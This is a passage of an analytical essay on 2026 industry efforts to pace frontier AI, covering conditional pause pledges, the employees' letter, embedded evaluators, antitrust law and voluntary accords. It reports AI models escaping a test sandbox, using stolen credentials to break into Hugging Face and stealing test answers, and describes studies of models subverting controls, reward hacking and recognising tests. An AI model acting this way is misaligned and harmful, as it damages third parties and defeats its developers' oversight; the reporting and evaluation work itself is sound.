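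The race models partly support them, because a firm that holds back alone can lose out without making the world any safer. But the argument also assumes that a careful company lowers the risk by staying in the race. Suppose its model would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a careless rival's would have a 20 per cent chance, and only the winner's model matters. If the careful company pauses, the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays and wins half the time, the risk is 15 per cent. Staying becomes the riskier choice if competition leads both companies to cut corners and adds more than five percentage points to the risk from each. One company's departure would relieve little of the competitive pressure if many rivals remained, which favours Anthropic's argument, but it might relieve a good deal if there were only two or three serious competitors.

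Critics reply that such clauses weaken a promise when it matters most. Fortune reported that OpenAI's provision about rivals drew criticism, and named Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 pause letter, in connection with it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same document, says that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with costly decisions in favour of safety, but argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

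An Anthropic board member described the new policy as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A company that promises to pause has a similar reason to bind itself in advance, since a pause will look least attractive when rivals are close. The counterargument is that a company, unlike Odysseus, has competitors, and that nobody is reassured by a promise they expect it to break. GovAI and others can at least hold Anthropic to the narrower promises it still makes.

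The defence is strongest if rivals would race whatever Anthropic did. It is weaker if some would hold back once they saw another company do so, because a visible pause could persuade them to do the same. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

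## The 2026 calls to slow down and the conditions attached to them

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's safety policy already made several precautions depend on what rivals did. On 4 June, the company attached the same kind of condition to slowing AI development as a whole. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, warned that AI systems might become capable of designing their own successors. They thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. They wrote that if such a slowdown could be verified, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

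### What the June posts promised

Besides warning of the danger, Anthropic told its rivals that it would expect to stop if they did. It was presenting its preferences as those of a player in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals would benefit from knowing this if it were true, but Aumann's objection applies, because a company that planned to keep racing could say the same.

The condition was also very hard to meet. Clark and Favaro wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The developers would have to settle what would start and end the pause and who would judge. Clark and Favaro expected verification to be harder than in arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly carried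 on could take the lead. Anthropic's only unconditional promises were to research verification and to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies. It could have paused alone immediately, but Clark and Favaro thought this would achieve much less, because it would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation they wanted.

OpenAI took a different position in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). In the accompanying statement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026), the company wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* contrasted this with Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI's statement was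 not a reply to Anthropic's post, since OpenAI published it a day earlier, on 3 June. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic described what it would do if its rivals slowed down and OpenAI described who should decide. However, a rival could learn less from OpenAI's statement, because OpenAI didn't say what it would do if governments decided nothing.

On 8 June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects, including by slowing frontier development when necessary. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress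 on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. OpenAI was therefore continuing the research that worried Anthropic, and it left the decision to slow that research to an organisation that did not exist.

The leaders' other proposals that summer also relied on government. On 10 June, Dario Amodei asked for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body", which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), developers would at first submit models for pre-release testing voluntarily, but the body's reviews could later become binding.

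### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week after Hassabis's proposal, OpenAI admitted that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger research model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment when the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

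Axios reported that Altman, who was a leading advocate of faster AI development, said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and was the first he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. OpenAI's pause didn't depend on its rivals, so this precaution wasn't coordinated.

Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He was alarmed that a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast was his own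 judgement, and he acknowledged that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage had been minimal. But the break-in was harder to dismiss than a prediction, and it was public, so every developer learned of it. In the race models, the least worried firm sets the pace, so an accident that changes such a firm's mind can do more to slow the race than another warning from a firm that is already worried.

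### One request from 1,200 employees

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was for the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

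The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines. In 2023, nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the extinction statement. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that Elon Musk's AI company was the only one conspicuously missing. Mowshowitz also reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, made on the day of publication with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

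| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These percentages are weak evidence of what other employees think, since the organisers seem to have focused on senior staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A researcher at Meta who privately thought the industry might need to slow down could now see that senior researchers at three competitors thought so too, and that they could see that senior researchers at Meta agreed. But this common knowledge was only about a possible need for mechanisms. The signatories didn't announce what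 their companies would do, and the letter, as Nolan points out, did not include a request for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, but this was not part of the letter's request.

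Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the wording was cautious. They could support preparing for a slowdown without believing that one was necessary yet, and without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, criticised the wording as vague. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack companies, he pointed out, while some of the signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice. The two risks would require different precautions, however. Better containment might deal with the first, but Soares doubts that any human security measure would stop a superintelligent machine. The signatories had postponed the kind of argument over definitions that the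 two hypothetical firms had about "dangerous self-improvement".

### Nine hours in September

Pachocki soon went further than the letter. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He included his own company, OpenAI, but didn't say when it would slow down or by how much.

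Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, he cited a sharp acceleration since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors such as METR continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
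2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. The first step does make the second easier, though, because outsiders can verify a limit on pace only if someone can see what the company is training.

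Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since the 2023 pause letter. A pause had made little sense to him then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive or to carry out cyberattacks, so studying them was like learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

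The second step alone probably could not provide that much time. Berkowitz reported that Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. With a lead of less than a year, American companies could not gain a full year without either Chinese cooperation or some way of extending the lead. Amodei also described several levels of global agreement, which ABC News summarises. He considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder. The least likely, in his view, was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would do the most to extend the available time.

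Musk quoted the essay an hour later and wrote "Dario is right." He had signed the 2023 pause letter, but his company's absence from the July letter had given rivals reason to doubt that he would still support a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the promise that day. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was right but "the details need working through".

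The agreement was probably less sudden than it looked. In an interview published in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), Altman said companies had to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. He gave the interview on the Friday, the day before Amodei's essay appeared. The companies were also under political pressure. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that by publicly putting safety first, the industry might avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

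Over the following days, Altman said he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported on 15 September that Altman had also said OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping.

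The table separates what each speaker offered unconditionally from what had to wait for someone else.

| Speaker | Unconditional | Waiting on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Research on verification, and talks with other companies and policymakers | A slowdown or pause, which waited on a means of verification and on rivals at or near the frontier |
| OpenAI, June | No promise about its own pace | Decisions about pace, which it left to democratic governments and an international body |
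| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No promise on behalf of their companies | The tools for pacing, which waited on Washington and an international effort |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Limits on pace, which waited on rivals and Washington, and whose size depended on the lead over China |
| Altman, September | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI, and some slowing without waiting for Congress | The coordinated plan he hinted at, which waited on rivals |
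| Musk, September | Agreement with Amodei | He stated no conditions |
| Hassabis, September | Agreement on the direction | The details, which the industry still had to work out |

The evaluators are the only specific precaution that two companies promised unconditionally. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, so it is also the closest these statements come to a coordinated precaution. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have made the promise anyway, or would withdraw it if Anthropic withdrew. Every statement of willingness to slow development either depended on someone else or left open how much the company would slow down. A rival that had followed all these statements could be fairly sure that the leaders wanted a slower race, but would not know what any of them would do next.

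### Why not simply slow down?

Many critics of the July letter thought the signatories were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. The AI Daily Brief found this to be the most common criticism, and quoted Steven Sinofsky's parody: "Please government, stop the very work I am doing".

The signatories answered by pointing to the problem of stopping alone, which arises in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An employee can't make an employer slow down by resigning, and a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. ABC News also reported that competition had driven much of the progress, that the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China, and that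 Anthropic and OpenAI had been heading for enormous share offerings.

This answer is weaker for the leading company. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, under which the developer with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research but would let everyone else use it. The leader could thereby delay the frontier's advance by roughly the length of its own lead. Howard thought the frontier would stop moving "by definition", but a competitor could use the model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to that competitor. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, and made the proposal to show that Anthropic, by using its best model for research, was doing the opposite of what its warnings implied. Amodei later described something similar as Anthropic's preferred way of pacing, with limits on the very best models and none on the companies catching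 up. Unlike that approach, Howard's rule requires only the leader's agreement.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, published in April, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether coordination was as hard as people assumed. She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei were all saying that AI posed a huge risk while apparently giving in to the race. She described them as rich, powerful and clever, and noted that one is a former world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. If the four talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, she asked, would it really fail to happen? She suggested that they might be able to win over the other people they needed and work out verification, and that they could even try calling China's leader.

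The events of 12 September support part of this argument. Four rivals with a history of feuds endorsed the same direction within a day, which suggests that people had exaggerated how hard it was to get them to agree in public. In theory, coordination is also easier when there are few developers.

But agreeing on a direction is easier than arranging a pause. Grace's question about verification is hard to answer because, as Anthropic's post explains, verification systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build and AI training is easier to hide. The four leaders also depend on boards, investors and staff, and other developers near the frontier could carry on without them. If the leaders met to agree on a pause, the meeting could become evidence against them in court. These obstacles don't refute Grace, because they would explain a failed attempt at a pause much better than they explain the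 lack of a serious attempt before the summer. Under her argument, the leaders have to show that they tried. The argument is also consistent with the possibility that some of them did not want a mutual pause enough to pursue one.

### A dare from David Sacks

On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests) or an election stunt.

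Sacks had spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he thought would harm the country. That makes sense if he expected them to refuse. But a refusal would reveal less than he suggested, because a sincere company that distrusts its rivals may also refuse. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking favourable rules, and that a sincere company would slow down alone one time in five while the other kind never would. If the company refuses, the observer's estimate that it is sincere should fall only from 50 to 44 per cent. If it slows down, the estimate should rise to 100 per cent. In credibility, at least, the companies therefore had much more to gain by slowing down than to lose by refusing.

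The companies had already taken some substantial steps short of full compliance. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before Sacks posted his challenge. Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Delaying a share offering costs a company more than endorsing an essay, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. The companies' actions in the following months are a better test than their statements that weekend.

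### The charge of regulatory capture

Others had suspected the companies' motives before Sacks did. When Amodei asked in June for government power to block AI models, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Chinese analysis *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called for the option of a pause. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that America's two leading labs wanted the government to promote limits on the whole sector.

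The timing of the share offering can support either side. Frightening claims about a product may make it look valuable, but investors do not usually want to hear that a company is prepared to stop developing it.

Amodei answered the charge that August in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He argued that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He wanted more rigorous tests for the most capable models than for the rest. He also thought pacing would hurt the leading companies' business and help their challengers, including those that publish their models' weights. In September, OpenAI also asked Congress to limit the safety requirements to "the handful of well-resourced" labs.

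Such exemptions are a good reply to the claim that the leaders want to burden small competitors with paperwork, but they don't show that a slowdown would be against the leaders' interests. Frontier companies spend huge sums to keep up with one another, and if they all slowed down together, each could save money without losing its place. A company that was catching up could threaten their lead, so exempting challengers would hurt the leaders, but only if a challenger had the money and chips to reach the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's model also finds that firms that care only about profit sometimes prefer to pace. A selfish motive would therefore not make a slowdown useless, but it is a reason not to let the companies set its terms alone.

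Dave Karpf makes this last point from the opposite political direction to Thierer, who fears too much regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks the plan trusts the industry to regulate itself, through measures that all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise if they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators without that backing would either earn far less than the engineers beside them, and might soon apply to join them, or take similar pay from the company's own funders. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at Enron.

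Amodei's plan partly answers this, since he wanted governments to make evaluators compulsory. Until they do, a company can dismiss its evaluators or restrict what they see. But evaluators could help rivals coordinate even without the power to stop a company. A company that slows down on the understanding that a rival will too mainly needs to hear promptly if the rival breaks its word. That would work only if the evaluators were free to report what they found, and independent enough for a competitor to believe them when they found nothing wrong.

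### Why the law suspects an agreement to slow down

Even leaders who trusted each other could break the law by agreeing on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. When rival manufacturers all agree to make less, prices rise because customers have nowhere else to go. An agreement among AI companies not to release better models would similarly leave customers with the old ones, and no company would have to worry about a competitor offering something better.

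Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published on the legal site Lawfare after Anthropic's June post, argues that a joint pause looks like just such an agreement. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

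- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk, because the law requires an agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so it functions much like a joint restriction.
- If the companies formally agree to pause, a court may treat the agreement as illegal per se.

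This puts the law at odds with the theory of coordination. Companies can rely on each other's restraint more if they make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish violations. Felstead points out that the same measures would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with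 them. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who would not be bound by a federal promise of leniency. These risks can deter a company from joining a pause even if a court might eventually have allowed it.

The problem is much smaller for other kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including joint safety tests, shared reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and common technical standards. None of these requires a company to sell less, although companies that exchange information must avoid revealing commercially sensitive plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that access to unreleased ones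 would attract regulators' attention.

Existing law protects some of this work. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm, but excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 cybersecurity law gives an antitrust exemption to companies that share threat information. Congress could extend either law to AI safety. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share threat information. Such an exemption would help with warnings about a new danger but would not cover a joint pause.

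Federal agencies could act sooner than Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new ones. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The statute would also solve much of the trust problem, because no company would have to rely on its rivals' promises alone.

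Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate, though Constantin noted that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one. Felstead supports only a narrow exemption with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion, arguing that AI companies need antitrust scrutiny as much as other powerful firms do. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They argue that safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure in the meantime.

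Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. On Felstead's analysis, he was right about anything OpenAI could decide for itself, such as admitting evaluators, delaying a model or moving staff to safety research. His remark weakens the excuse that the law prevented companies from taking any precautions. It does not apply to the second step of Amodei's plan, in which several companies would agree on how fast to go.

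## What the companies did between September and December 2026

In the twelve weeks after the endorsements of 12 September, frontier developers let outside evaluators into their offices, signed two voluntary agreements and postponed some training. They also released the most capable models the public had ever used. The table lists the main precautions, starting with a pause at OpenAI that came before the endorsements.

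| Measure | Date | Who adopted it | Can outsiders check it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | August, and 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Hardly | OpenAI's own security incidents |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Six companies | Only through auditors who work with each company | A government initiative |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Anthropic | Partly, through published reports | Amodei's promise, and work with METR that had already begun |
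| Paris Call | 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Only where outside testing is "appropriate" | A government initiative |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Announced 16 November | OpenAI | Partly, through published reports | Altman's promise to match Anthropic, and the Accord |
| A delayed training run, a 14-day wait and a pause in releases | Announced 30 November | Anthropic | The pause in releases, yes; the rest only from inside | Anthropic's own concerns about security and pace |
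| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for early 2027 at the latest | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet | The collapse of a plan for federal oversight |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is another evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models had attacked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the METR team had desks, company equipment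 and internal tools.

Some of this was under way before Amodei promised it. METR's first assessment began a month before the essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The public promise may still have widened METR's access and made that access harder to withdraw.

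Such access matters because outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it, and many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise a test.

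METR published its findings on 5 November, after conducting about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered figures nearer 1.3 or 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

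According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this was too high, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold, so a rival who read only the public version would not have known how close the company was to it.

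Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but left METR free to state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, but it poses a problem for any agreement on pace, because the details that would best convince a rival may also help the rival go faster. An evaluator can avoid this problem by studying the evidence and publishing only its conclusions, but that works only if the rival trusts the evaluator.

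Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. However, METR's reports could reassure a rival that trusted them, and OpenAI soon gave METR access as well.

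### A narrower version at OpenAI

Nine weeks after Altman promised to match Anthropic, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. They are METR; Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are scheming against their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings; and Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI.

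The largest task described in any detail is in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller task, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

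These assessors have less freedom than an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would make it difficult to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

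By 4 December, Nightingale researchers were warning that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. However, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. This is very useful to a rival developer, who can give a reassuring report less weight if they know what the assessors were not allowed to see.

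It is unclear whether OpenAI let evaluators in because Anthropic had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the Accord but falls short of the promise. If the promise was the cause, one developer took a precaution because another did, which is a weak form of coordinated precaution. If the Accord was the cause, the government deserves more credit. Both probably contributed, since OpenAI made the promise before the Accord existed but carried out something closer to the Accord's terms.

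The pilot is a first phase, and Anthropic's arrangement also started with a small team. With METR inside both companies, one evaluator could in principle use the same method at both and tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, but the companies have not agreed on a pace.

### Three agreements with little force

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and Anthropic has said it also signed. The companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech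 Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Free Press Journal described it as "morally binding" in its headline, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praises the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

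None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company can provide most of them without its rivals' help. The Accord's advantage is the range of companies it covers. Meta's leaders dismissed the extinction warning in 2023, and Musk's company was missing from the employees' letter in July, yet both companies accepted outside audits in September. As with the White House commitments of 2023, the government obtained modest promises from companies that disagreed about the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the signing that the public needed confidence that the technology worked as intended, which a company can want without fearing a catastrophe.

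Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning their own safety body. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, they first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, it had a tentative name, but the companies had not announced a chief executive or published any enforcement powers. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

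They modelled the Standards Authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a government agency. A frontier developer could leave the Standards Authority as soon as a standard became expensive to follow. Certifying auditors would still be useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the lack of standards for embedded evaluators, and rivals would have more reason to believe an auditor that all three had accepted.

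The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security brought in other governments on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts are valuable because no company can produce them alone, and an alert from OpenAI about an attack like the one on Hugging Face could help everyone else. But an agreement on the pace of development would give its members little assurance if Google and Meta, two wealthy developers, stayed out of it too.

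### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. Its two-week pause in August, which Axios reported on the 18th, followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October.

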